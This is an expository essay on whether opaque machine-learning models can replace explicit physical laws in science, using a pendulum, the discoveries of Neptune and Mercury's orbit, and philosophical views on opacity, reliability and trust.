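# Black-box scientific models and explicit physical rules: trust, error detection and insight

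## Two ways to predict nature: a written law and a trained network

Scientists can predict how a natural system will behave with two broad kinds of model. An explicit model consists of rules that people have written down and can read, such as a set of equations in which every quantity has a name. The other kind is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. The best-known version is the neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Networks typically have millions of these numbers, and the largest have trillions, according to Buijsman and Durán (2024) in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. Nobody chooses the numbers by hand, and in a large network nobody can say what any one of them stands for. A model is called opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from inputs to outputs.

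Opaque models now predict protein shapes, the weather and much else, and scientists and philosophers disagree about how far they can replace explicit ones. A pendulum illustrates most of the dispute. Physicists know the law that governs its motion, so they can check both kinds of model against the right answer.

### The pendulum from a written law

An explicit model of this sort has variables, a law that connects them, constants that someone has measured, and assumptions under which the law holds. For the pendulum the variables are the time t and the angle θ between the rod and the vertical. The constants are the length L and the acceleration due to gravity g, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Villarino (2012), in *The AGM Simple Pendulum*, lists the assumptions: the weight is a single point, the rod is rigid and has no mass, the pivot has no friction, and there is no air resistance. Newton's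 second law then gives the equation of motion:

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

In words, gravity always accelerates the weight back toward the vertical, in proportion to the sine of the angle.

People usually use this equation to find the period T, the time for one full swing out and back. No finite combination of ordinary functions gives T exactly, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ (in radians). This makes the equation easy to solve and gives T = 2π√(L/g). The formula doesn't include the angle, so it gives a one-metre pendulum a period of 2.01 seconds however far it swings.

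The replacement is harmless only for small swings. At 20 degrees the angle is 0.349 radians and its sine is 0.342, a gap of about 2 percent. At 90 degrees the two numbers are 1.571 and 1. The real pull toward the vertical is therefore weaker than the shortcut makes it, and the real pendulum takes longer. How much longer follows from the original equation, without any new measurement. With θ now standing for the widest angle of the swing, the full answer is a series:

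T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + ...)

At 20 degrees the extra terms add about 0.8 percent to the period, and at 90 degrees about 18 percent. Daniel Bernoulli published the θ²/16 term in the 1740s. The theory also provides guaranteed bounds on the simple formula's error, which we can find without computing any of the series. A pair of inequalities that Villarino quotes implies that the true period at 90 degrees is between 11 and 25 percent longer than the simple formula gives.

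The stated assumptions also help when a measurement disagrees with the model. In *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, Lima and Arun compared the exact theory with earlier stopwatch measurements and found that above 35 degrees the measured periods were systematically longer than predicted. The cause was air resistance, which the model leaves out. To reduce its effect, they built a pendulum from a 0.4-kilogram lead cylinder and 1.5 metres of sewing thread, and timed it with a laser beam. Their readings, up to 90 degrees, were closer to the theoretical curve. An explicit model gives the experimenter a list of possible causes to check, although the list will not include a cause that nobody thought of.

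Most systems of practical interest are much more complicated than this, and a computer has to solve their equations step by step. A physics-based model, such as a conventional weather model, is an explicit model built on physical laws and usually solved this way.

### The pendulum from a trained network

Now suppose someone has a table of measurements but no law. Each row records the widest angle of one swing of a one-metre pendulum and the swing's period, measured with a stopwatch. These rows are the training data, the examples used to fit a learned model.

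The network consists of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice, ReLU, returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A layer is a row of units, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer.

The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. A loss function measures how worthless, usually by adding up the squared differences between the predicted and the recorded periods. Training then lowers the loss by a procedure called gradient descent. For each weight w, the computer calculates the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would change if w changed a little, and takes a small step downhill:

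new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The computer repeats this over the whole table until the loss stops falling.

de Miranda, de Lima and Farias (2025), in *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists*, go through the procedure with a single unit and five readings of the velocity of a body under constant acceleration. After 100 passes the error is about one ten-millionth. In their table the velocity is always half the time, so the unit's weight has to finish close to 0.5, and a physicist can read it off as the acceleration. A network this small is about as legible as an equation. The legibility disappears as units multiply and layers pile up, because each weight then matters only in combination with all the others.

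Besides checking the training loss, researchers hold back some examples as a test set. They accept the network if it predicts those examples well, and otherwise change the settings and train again (Stein and Raidl, 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*). This guards against a network that has merely memorised its table. But the test examples normally come from the same source as the training data. If every swing in the table is below 20 degrees, so is every swing in the test. The test therefore does not measure how well the network predicts a swing of 90 degrees, which is out-of-sample, meaning outside the range or kind of cases in the training data.

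Below 20 degrees the network may do very well, and may even beat the textbook formula, since it can fit the slight lengthening of the period that the formula misses. At larger angles, its predictions depend on how it is built. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) use the example of the curve x², which is also, to a first approximation, the shape of the pendulum's correction. A ReLU network can only join straight segments, and training places the joints where the curve bends. If the data run from −3 to 3, there are no data beyond 3 to produce another joint, so the last segment continues with a slope of about 6. At x = 6 it reaches 27, where the true value is 36, and the gap keeps growing. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks quickly become straight lines in every direction from the origin.

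Networks built from other units fail differently. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are standard in language models, followed the parabola fairly well up to x = 6, but at x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

The same arithmetic works for the pendulum. If the network's last segment has the slope of the true curve at 20 degrees, it predicts a period at 90 degrees about 6 percent above the small-swing value (2.13 seconds), but the true increase is 18 percent (2.37 seconds). The data may not even determine the slope. A single straight line can stay within 0.1 percent of the true curve from 0 to 20 degrees, and Lima and Arun give 0.1 percent as the typical error of a stopwatch measurement. Extended to 90 degrees, that line predicts an increase of only 3 percent. Unless there are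 enough readings to average the error away, someone with this table has no good way to choose between the two networks, and both predict much too short a period for wide swings.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) proves that when noise dominates, no test inside the training range can separate candidate models that differ outside it. In the same paper, the output of a network fitted to sin x between −π and π flattened out beyond that range. A network of the same design kept its error below 1 percent when the researchers supplied sin x and cos x as inputs.

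Neither failure is inevitable. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network fitted to a function made of straight pieces, such as the absolute value of x, can continue it correctly to any distance if the data cover every corner. They also report that when the input is unfamiliar, the predictions of networks with very many inputs often drift toward a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. They consider this more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a wild one.

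Neither the written formula nor the network warns its user when it is applied outside its range. For a pendulum swinging from 90 degrees, T = 2π√(L/g) gives 2.01 seconds, with no sign that anything is wrong. The formula's limit appears in its derivation, at the step where sin θ became θ, and anyone who has the derivation can find that step, work out how much error it introduces and undo it. The network has no such step. Nothing in its weights marks 20 degrees as a boundary, and it produces a period for 90 degrees by the same operations it uses at 10. Its users could add an instruction not to go above 20 degrees, which is easy with one input, but with thousands of inputs it can be hard to say what the range of the training data is. Buijsman and Durán cite a network, built to stand in for part of a climate model, that could not handle sea-surface warming of more than 4 kelvin because the temperatures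 went beyond those in its training data.

### What people do not know about an opaque model

Philosophers discuss these matters as "epistemic opacity", where "epistemic" means "related to knowledge". The usual definition comes from Paul Humphreys, who was writing in 2009 about computer simulations, which can also be opaque. He proposed that a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a time t exactly when that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. A process can therefore be opaque to one person but clear to another, or to the same person later. The definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant, although much depends on this. Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that the definition is too narrow even for simulations. When applied to neural networks, it also fails to distinguish between three kinds of ignorance.

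Stein and Raidl call not knowing how training shaped a network "learning opacity". They stress that researchers can have all the data, code and settings needed to rerun the training and still be unable to predict what a change in the set-up will do. In one experiment they cite, using a different spread of random starting weights changed the error on the test set by as much as 12 percent.

Or someone may not know how the trained network gets from a given input to its output. They can inspect every multiplication, but a person can't take in several million of them as a reason for the output.

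Finally, someone may not know which real-world patterns the network's fitted function has captured, or whether they are the ones that matter. The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models.

A model can be clear in one of these respects and opaque in another. A pendulum network with a single layer of twelve ReLU units contains only 37 numbers, and anyone with a calculator can use it to work out the period from the angle in a few minutes. But none of those numbers is g, and none of them expresses the fact that the sine of an angle grows more slowly than the angle itself. A reader who had only the network would not find out why wide swings take longer. Sullivan's example of a network that classifies skin moles, which Buijsman and Durán discuss, is roughly the reverse. Nobody can follow how the network gets from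 a photograph to a classification, but there is already good medical evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with its type.

### The questions and the positions

The dispute over opaque models in science is about whether to trust an output, how anyone would notice a wrong one, and what people can learn from the model besides its predictions. An answer to one of these questions need not settle the others. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses AlphaFold 2, a network that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Beisbart thinks the network's record justifies people in believing its next prediction, or at least in treating it as an excellent approximation. On whether the network provides an understanding of how proteins fold, Beisbart says only that it might.

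There are four main positions. Some people hold that science should rely on explicit rules because people can read them, and so can check and learn from them. Others reply that a thoroughly tested record is reason enough to trust a model, even if nobody can follow how it works. A third group builds known physics into learned models, often as hybrids that combine written laws with fitted parts, hoping to keep the accuracy of learned models while constraining them with physical laws. A fourth uses learning to recover explicit models, by searching data or a trained network for a short equation that people can read.

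## The case for explicit rules

Defenders of explicit models argue that people can do things with written assumptions that they cannot do with a million fitted weights. Few claim that explicit models always predict better. Some of their arguments apply only to models that people can read, while others apply to any model that is simple or has passed varied tests.

### Knowing where a model applies

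Scientists usually state the range of a traditional model in terms that anyone can measure, such as small swings, low pressures or speeds far below that of light. A user with a new case can take the same measurements and withhold the prediction if they fall outside that range. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) argues that this is much harder with a deep neural network (one with many layers), because such networks are attractive precisely because nobody has to specify which features of the data matter. Without knowing which features the network uses, researchers can't say which of them must stay within bounds. They can describe how they collected the training data, but they may leave out a condition that mattered.

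This argument requires readable inputs, but the model itself need not be readable. Scorzato's comparison includes random forests, which are large collections of automatically built decision trees. Hardly anyone could follow hundreds of trees, but the trees use a limited set of well-defined features, so their users can still state a range. A written range also covers only the conditions that someone has thought of. Scorzato points out that physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before they discovered that the laws do not always hold. Until then, textbooks had no reason to include a limit on speed.

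### Testing the parts one at a time

Scientists assemble an explicit model from pieces, many of which come from other fields and have passed tests there. Newton's law of gravitation is such a piece. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

and experiment has to supply only the constant G. Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, a perspective article in the journal Frontiers in Physics, stress that apples, billiard balls and the Moon all give the same value, about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. If two experiments disagreed about G, physicists would know that something was wrong with the law or with one of the experiments. Nobody makes this demand of a network's weights. When researchers adapt a trained network to a new task, Scorzato notes, they usually let the weights move as far as they like from their old values.

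The parts of a model need a meaning of their own, so that someone can compare each part with a measurement. Physics-based models meet this condition only partly. Climate modellers, for example, adjust uncertain constants in their treatment of clouds until the whole model resembles the observed climate, and an error in one part can then hide an error in another. Researchers can test even an opaque network on its own if it does one job inside a larger model and its inputs and outputs are named physical quantities.

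### When predictions fail: Neptune and Mercury

A failed prediction may also help scientists find out what is missing. The two standard examples come from astronomy and had opposite outcomes.

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. By the 1840s the planet was about two arcminutes, or a fifteenth of the Moon's width, from its predicted place. The prediction relied on Newton's law of gravity and a list of the known planets and their masses, so at least one of these had to be wrong. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity followed a different rule at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each kept the law and supposed that the list was incomplete. They calculated how an extra planet would pull Uranus off course, and looked for the mass and orbit that would best remove the discrepancies. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched near Le Verrier's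 position from the Berlin observatory and found Neptune less than one degree away. However, the orbit Le Verrier had calculated was about a fifth too large, and the mass was about twice Neptune's.

Le Verrier then found a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts around the orbit by about 574 arcseconds a century. The pull of the other planets explains about 531 arcseconds. The remaining 43 are so few that a full turn at that rate would take three million years. In 1859 Le Verrier again kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed unseen matter, either a planet inside Mercury's orbit, called Vulcan, or a group of smaller bodies. Several observers reported seeing Vulcan, but nobody could confirm the sightings.

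Others tried changing the law. Asaph Hall showed in 1894 that Mercury would move as observed if the force fell off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But the new exponent would have to apply to the Moon as well, and within a decade Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's orbit had ruled it out. The answer came in November 1915 from Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which gives an extra advance in each orbit of

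6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's long axis, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury, the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. Einstein got this number without fitting any constant to Mercury.

Astronomers could tell from the misfit how large the missing effect was, but for 56 years they could not tell which assumption was false. Le Verrier's success with Neptune had made another hidden planet seem the natural explanation. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, emphasise that Einstein started work on the new theory from abstract principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and not from data about Mercury. He did use Mercury as a check. In 1913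 he and Michele Besso calculated the advance from an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds.

So people can keep using explicit laws for too long, even when everyone can read them. The astronomers had no better law until 1915, though, and Newton's was wrong about Mercury by less than one part in ten million of each orbit. Hansen and Succi give a more modest example, an early theory by Hansen and others of how two fluids flow together through porous material. The theory lacked an essential quantity, which Hansen and his colleagues noticed only when they ran computations.

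If astronomers had instead fitted a neural network to the past positions of Uranus, they would have noticed its errors, but retraining it on the new positions would have absorbed Neptune's pull into the weights, and nothing in the weights would have corresponded to a planet. A network that took a list of bodies and their masses as inputs would have been more useful, because astronomers could have added a body and watched the result without knowing how the network worked inside. A readable model is not enough either. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which planets move on circles carried by other circles, was entirely readable, but its followers could absorb many discrepancies by adjusting the circles or adding more. To learn from a misfit, scientists need a model that is too rigid to fit everything and has named parts they can change.

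Shalyt and colleagues make the stronger claim that an opaque predictor can never go through the kind of crisis that ends an established theory, because its users can only optimise it again. They trace the point to the philosopher Mario Bunge, who they say held that a theory dealing only with inputs and outputs lacks "conceptual handles" that anyone could question or prove wrong. In *A General Black Box Theory*, Bunge (1963) constructed such a theory, covering any system that responds to stimuli, to show what the approach could and could not do. He called it "superficial" because it ignored the structure of the box.

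But Bunge uses "black box" differently from people who apply the term to neural networks. *Phenomenological Theories* defines black box theories as those whose variables are all external, like temperature, with nothing that represents hidden parts such as atoms. His examples include thermodynamics, whose equations anyone can read, and which a working perpetual-motion machine would refute. His complaint is therefore about missing mechanisms, and it would apply to some explicit models too. A bad forecast also proves a pure predictor wrong, although its users can't trace the error to a particular part.

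### Carrying a short law to new cases

Einstein's equations also implied that light passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and expeditions to the solar eclipse of 1919 measured a deflection close to that. Defenders of explicit rules often argue that only a short law can extend from planetary orbits to something as different as starlight.

Hansen and Succi express the idea as a ratio, f = D/P, where D is the number of data a model fits and P is the number of adjustable parameters it needs. Newton's law fits a huge range of data with one parameter, so its f is enormous. The Standard Model of particle physics has 19 parameters, which some physicists consider ugly. For large networks, f can be below 1. A model with few parameters can't adjust to fit the chance features of its data, so if it fits a great variety of data, it has probably captured something that holds more widely.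 Enrico Fermi dismissed a theory of Freeman Dyson's for having too many parameters, quoting John von Neumann's remark that he could fit an elephant with four.

However, a model's parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well it generalizes. Hansen and Succi acknowledge that networks with more parameters than data points often predict unseen cases well, and that no systematic theory explains why.

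*AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* (Coveney and Highfield, 2026), a more pessimistic article in the same journal, cites an experiment in which researchers trained a network on the orbits of celestial bodies and then adapted it to new problems in mechanics. The network had found shortcuts specific to each task instead of Newton's law, although the law follows from the acceleration, which is the second derivative of the positions. Coveney and Highfield also argue that meaningless correlations come to outnumber real ones as datasets grow. This is easy to see when the number of variables grows. A thousand unrelated variables form 499,500 pairs, and a test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand will find a correlation in about 500 of them. But more measurements of the same variables make chance correlations easier to expose, so the argument does not count against large datasets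 in general.

Whether a short law exists depends on the subject. Shalyt and colleagues attribute much of physics' success to the separation of scales, which lets engineers describe water flowing in a pipe without following its molecules. They accept that accurate prediction without an explanation may be the best anyone can do where processes at different scales cannot be separated, as in parts of chemistry and biology.

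This argument depends on a law being simple and having passed tests in varied conditions, not on people being able to read it. A program that used Newton's law would extrapolate just as well if nobody could inspect it.

### Why Scorzato thinks a test score is not enough

All these arguments concern how far to trust a model in cases nobody has checked. Scorzato argues that no statistic like the error rate on held-out examples, which many users of machine learning would cite, is enough to decide this, either for explicit models or for networks.

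He begins by distinguishing statistical from systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from sources whose probability distribution is known, such as well-understood instrument noise. All other uncertainty is systematic, including the possibility that the model is wrong. Scientists can estimate systematic errors only by adding assumptions about them. More data will not remove this need, because infinitely many models fit any finite set of data and make different predictions about the next case. For example, if any chosen prediction is added to the data, a sufficiently flexible neural network has some setting of its weights that fits both. An error rate on held-out examples is therefore informative only if future cases will resemble past ones, which is another assumption. Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to the possible settings of a model, do not help with this because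 they already assume a particular family of models.

Scorzato argues that if reliability rests on assumptions nobody can fully test, the best available substitute is to ask how simple those assumptions are. He defines a model's epistemic complexity as the length of the shortest available statement of all the assumptions needed to derive its results, including whatever connects its terms to measurements. Without the requirement about measurements, someone could define "p-cat-ness" as a network's verdict on whether a picture shows a cat, then describe the whole network in one line as answering "cat" if p-cat-ness is high. Scorzato does not count p-cat-ness as measurable, because changes too small for a person to see can switch the network's verdict from near-certain cat to near-certain dog.

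He estimates that a traditional model, together with the science it borrows, takes roughly 100 to 10,000 characters to state. A network takes far more, because its results can depend on its random starting weights. Nobody has found simple rules for which of these details matter, so the statement has to include them all. A conventional simulation may also use random numbers, but scientists usually know that the particular numbers make no difference and can leave them out.

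This definition answers a common objection, that nobody can follow the millions of steps in a conventional weather simulation either. Scorzato agrees but thinks this does not matter, because a few equations determine all the steps. In his view, interpreting a model means knowing its assumptions. People who do not know them can't say precisely what they are trusting. They also find it harder to improve the model, since a simple model can change in only a few ways, whereas an adjustment to a network may improve one thing and damage another without anyone noticing.

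Scorzato does not conclude that scientists should reject networks. He prefers the simpler model only when the models are equally accurate, and for many of the problems that networks handle, no simpler model is as accurate. He also sees no problem with using a network when someone will check each output independently, as when a network generates candidate drug molecules for a laboratory to test.

Scorzato's point that statistics depend on assumptions is sound, but it applies equally to careless use of explicit models. His step from simplicity to reliability is weaker, because he uses simplicity as a surrogate for reliability without showing that shorter assumptions are more likely to be true. Vulcan is a difficult case for him, because adding one small planet was a much shorter amendment than a new theory of space and time, yet the planet did not exist.

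### How learned models can bias later research

*Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (Hogg and Villar, 2024) describes two ways a learned model with a good test score can still mislead the scientists who use its output.

Emulators are learned models trained to reproduce the output of a physics-based model with less computation. Cosmologists need them because comparing observations with theory can take more simulations than they can run. Hogg and Villar imagine two experiments that rely on the same kind of emulator. Experiment A finds what everyone expected, and experiment B finds something very surprising about the masses of neutrinos. An error in the emulator could have produced either result, and the only way to find out is to repeat the analysis with the full simulations, which is very expensive. Funders will be far more willing to pay for rechecking B than A. Errors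 that produce surprises are therefore more likely to be corrected than errors that hide them, which biases the published results toward what scientists already believed.

Hogg and Villar argue that an emulator greatly widens the gap between the computation needed for an analysis and the computation needed to check it, even if full simulations also take too much computation to repeat. They add that checking matters more with an emulator, because it does not compute exactly what the simulation does. Tests help, but in cosmology there are too many possible starting conditions for any set of tests to cover.

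The argument is a thought experiment, and Hogg and Villar do not document a real case. The bias arises from how people choose what to check, so a rule for choosing could reduce it. For example, a funder might recheck one in ten results at random, though this would leave most of the errors in place. Readability would help more directly. Hogg and Villar say that fully explainable methods would solve or greatly ease the problem, because scientists could then look for the error without running the simulations.

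The other bias affects labels, the values that a learned model assigns to objects nobody has measured directly. Hogg and Villar built an artificial set of stars in which those near the centre of a galaxy are older on average. They trained a network on 4,096 stars to estimate age from spectrum-like data, then used it to label 100,000 more stars of exactly the same kind. Its estimates for individual stars showed no strong bias. But when they plotted average estimated age against distance from the centre, the result was wrong at the edges by about 30 times its apparent uncertainty.

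A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that the average age in the training data is 7 and that the spectra contain only weak information. Training the network to keep its squared error low then pulls its estimates toward the average. If it pulls them a fifth of the way, a group of central stars with an average age of 12 receives an average estimate of 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 11. For one star, an error of 1 is hard to detect against a random scatter of, say, 2. Averaging 10,000 stars reduces the scatter to 2/√10,000 = 0.02, but the error of 1 remains because all the estimates are shifted in the same direction. The usual validation does not reveal the problem, since stars with an estimated age of 11 have an average true age of 11.

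Hogg and Villar advise anyone who wants the relation between age and position to use only the 4,096 measured stars, which will give a less precise but unbiased answer.

This second bias can arise in transparent models too. A linear formula's predictions would also be pulled toward the average if someone fitted it in the same way to equally weak data, even with every coefficient visible. The remedy is to know how an estimator behaves and how people will later use its output.

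Hogg and Villar answer the question in their title with "Both". They recommend flexible learned models for the parts of a project that nobody needs to understand, such as removing the glow of the Milky Way from maps of the cosmic microwave background. Such models can also strengthen a causal claim, because an effect is more likely to be real if even a very flexible model of the instrument and the background cannot account for it.

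### Models that are readable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts learning from data but wants the resulting model to be readable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. People often respond to such failures with post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method to account for an opaque model's output after training. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use it in place of the model. If it matches in nine cases out of ten, a user does not know which cases it gets wrong. The explanation is also a second model to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

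Rudin argues that it would be better to constrain the model from the start, for instance by limiting it to a few rules or a curve that can only rise. She calls it a myth that this must make the model less accurate, and cites her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, which used records going back to the 1890s. The algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent. The team made much larger gains when it could interpret the results, notice mistakes in the data and process the data again. In criminal justice, three rules using only age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

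*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, gives a reason for results like these. When outcomes are noisy, many different models tend to fit almost equally well, and some of them are usually simple. Statisticians call this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect. It supports Rudin's case where the data are noisy tables of meaningful quantities, such as medical or financial records. It does not show that a simple model exists for every scientific problem, and nobody has found a short set of rules that predicts protein structures as well as AlphaFold 2.

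The same effect limits what anyone can learn by reading a model. The statistician Leo Breiman used it to argue against explicit statistical models, because if many of them fit equally well, the fit cannot show which one generated the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses the effect to argue against Breiman's belief that accurate models must be complex, but she does not think that scientists need a single simple model to investigate causes. Anyone can see what a three-rule model of rearrest does, but if many other short rule lists predict equally well, the three rules are poor evidence of why people are rearrested.

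## The case for trusting a model on its record

Defenders of opaque models argue that a trained network can earn belief in much the same way as an instrument. If it keeps giving right answers in sufficiently varied tests, scientists may believe its next answer, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Duede (2022) recalls in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could explain how lenses magnified. Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) includes the example of doctors, who rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

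### Computational reliabilism

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek worked this idea into a theory, computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They start from Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine raises the chance of a good cup tomorrow, and a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. Applied to computing, the principle is roughly this:

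If a person believes a result because a computer simulation produced it, and the simulation is reliable, then the belief is justified.

A person can be justified in trusting a simulation without knowing the steps inside it. In Goldman's version of this view, they do not even have to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too lenient for science, where people are expected to defend their methods. They ask for reasons to think the simulation is reliable and reasons to trust the checks that support that conclusion, but they admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

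Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence for trusting a model. The strongest is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements. Another is robustness, meaning that models built in different ways agree. In their example, Marco Ajelli's team simulated an epidemic in Italy with two programs, one that followed individual people and one that moved groups between regions. The programs agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second program predicted an epidemic 5 to 10 percent larger, and the team traced the difference to its assumption that people within a group mix evenly. The predicted timing therefore deserves more trust than the predicted size. Durán and Formanek also count a technique's past successes and failures, and expert judgement, which they consider weak evidence on its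 own.

Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence for reliability into three types: technical performance, the model's connection with established science, and scrutiny by other people, such as attempts to replicate a result. In this theory, a model is reliable if it tends to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A good record is evidence of that tendency but does not guarantee it.

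Durán's main example is a network with an excellent record that he thinks nobody should believe. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish convicted or wanted criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of separation, meaning it would correctly rank a pair of photographs, one from each group, about 95 percent of the time. To rule out memorisation, Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent. Durán still judges the network unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects these with the distance between a person's eyes.

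This defence of opaque models requires much more than a test score, and is closer to Scorzato's position than the slogan "trust the record" suggests. But Durán offers no rule for weighing one kind of evidence against another, so when a high score conflicts with poor scientific grounding, someone has to use their judgement. Whether a process is "mostly right" also depends on which cases people count. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that comparing doctors with a diagnostic system can give different results at different levels of detail. Durán accepts that reliability may be local. IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnoses.

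Shen goes further than Durán, arguing that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while being able to read it is neither. A trained model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so users can specify the inputs and tasks they care about and what counts as success, then gather evidence on exactly that. This works well if they can obtain such cases with known answers. For a climate that nobody has measured, they cannot check the model's outputs, however many times they run it.

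### Breiman's two cultures and Anderson's "end of theory"

Statisticians had a similar argument earlier. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests, divided his profession into two camps. The first assumes that a particular kind of random process generated the data, such as a straight line plus noise, then estimates the constants and draws conclusions from them. The second treats nature's mechanism as unknown and looks for any function that predicts new data well. Breiman put 98 percent of statisticians in the first camp and thought that this had harmed the field. He argued that conclusions drawn from the constants are about the model and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly, which the usual checks of fit seldom reveal. He regarded accuracy on new cases as better evidence that a model had captured something real.

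Breiman wanted statisticians to use both approaches. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, made a more extreme claim in "The End of Theory" (2008). He wrote that with enough data, scientists could stop forming hypotheses and let algorithms find patterns, because "correlation is enough". His example was Google, which ranked web pages without any theory of why one page was better than another.

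Google supplied a counterexample with Flu Trends, launched later that year, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches. Its estimates matched the official figures well at first, but by early 2013 it was estimating more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the official figures. A correlation between searches and illness holds only while people keep searching in the same way, and nobody could tell from the data when that would change. Durán's demand for a connection with established science directly contradicts Anderson.

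### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in trusting deep networks, but argues that none of the familiar reasons for trust explains why. A model's record alone is not enough to justify trust, because networks with the same test score can behave very differently in use. In many fields, extreme cases are also much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so a test set may contain few of the cases that matter.

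A network also differs from a physical instrument. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a measurable charge. The thing being measured causes the reading whether or not the user understands how, which is why Galileo could trust his telescope. No physical process of this kind connects a network's output with its subject.

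Scientists have another reason to trust a computer simulation. They know the principles behind its procedure and the conditions under which those principles hold. They know a network's arithmetic but not its principles, if it has any. A physicist may also trust an expert, such as a mathematician who vouches for a theorem, but only because somebody has read the proof. Nobody can read whatever reasons a network may have. Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification, and suggests that it may come from experimenting on networks as scientists experiment on nature.

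The contrast with instruments seems weaker than Duede makes it. A trained network is at least as stable as mercury in a tube. A thermometer is easier to trust because it responds to one quantity, so people can test it every few degrees and find its limits. A network that takes in photographs has many thousands of inputs, and no test can cover more than a tiny part of their combinations. If this is the reason, the difference is one of degree, and a network with three or four physical inputs could be tested almost as thoroughly as a thermometer.

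### How much opacity matters depends on the goal

Paul Humphreys feared that machine learning would push people out of the centre of science. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) replies that scientists keep control of a method to the extent that they can establish whether it meets the standards of their field and can trace how it works. Ratti argues that opacity reduces this control only for "a narrow set of scientific goals".

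In cancer genomics, biologists who want to explain a cancer look for its mechanism, meaning which molecules act on which others and in what order. A large learned model is useless for this because nobody can match its parts and connections to molecules and their interactions. But biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types, and for this they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the model produced those classes. People also choose the question, the training data and the measure of success, so they still control much of the process.

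"Narrow" is an odd word for goals that include explanation, which many scientists consider the main purpose of their work. Ratti also warns that the tools can change a field's goals by leading biologists to put prediction and classification ahead of mechanisms. Opacity can cause trouble even in classification. Ratti mentions networks that classify medical images by irrelevant information in the picture. A comparison with outside measurements will expose such a shortcut only if the new cases lack that information.

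### Large simulations can be opaque too

Defenders of opaque models also reply that the physics-based models critics prefer are often opaque themselves. A climate model can have more than a million lines of code, written by many people over decades, and nobody knows all of it. In 2018 the philosopher Eric Winsberg wrote that climate modellers do not always fully understand which features of their models account for the models' successes and failures.

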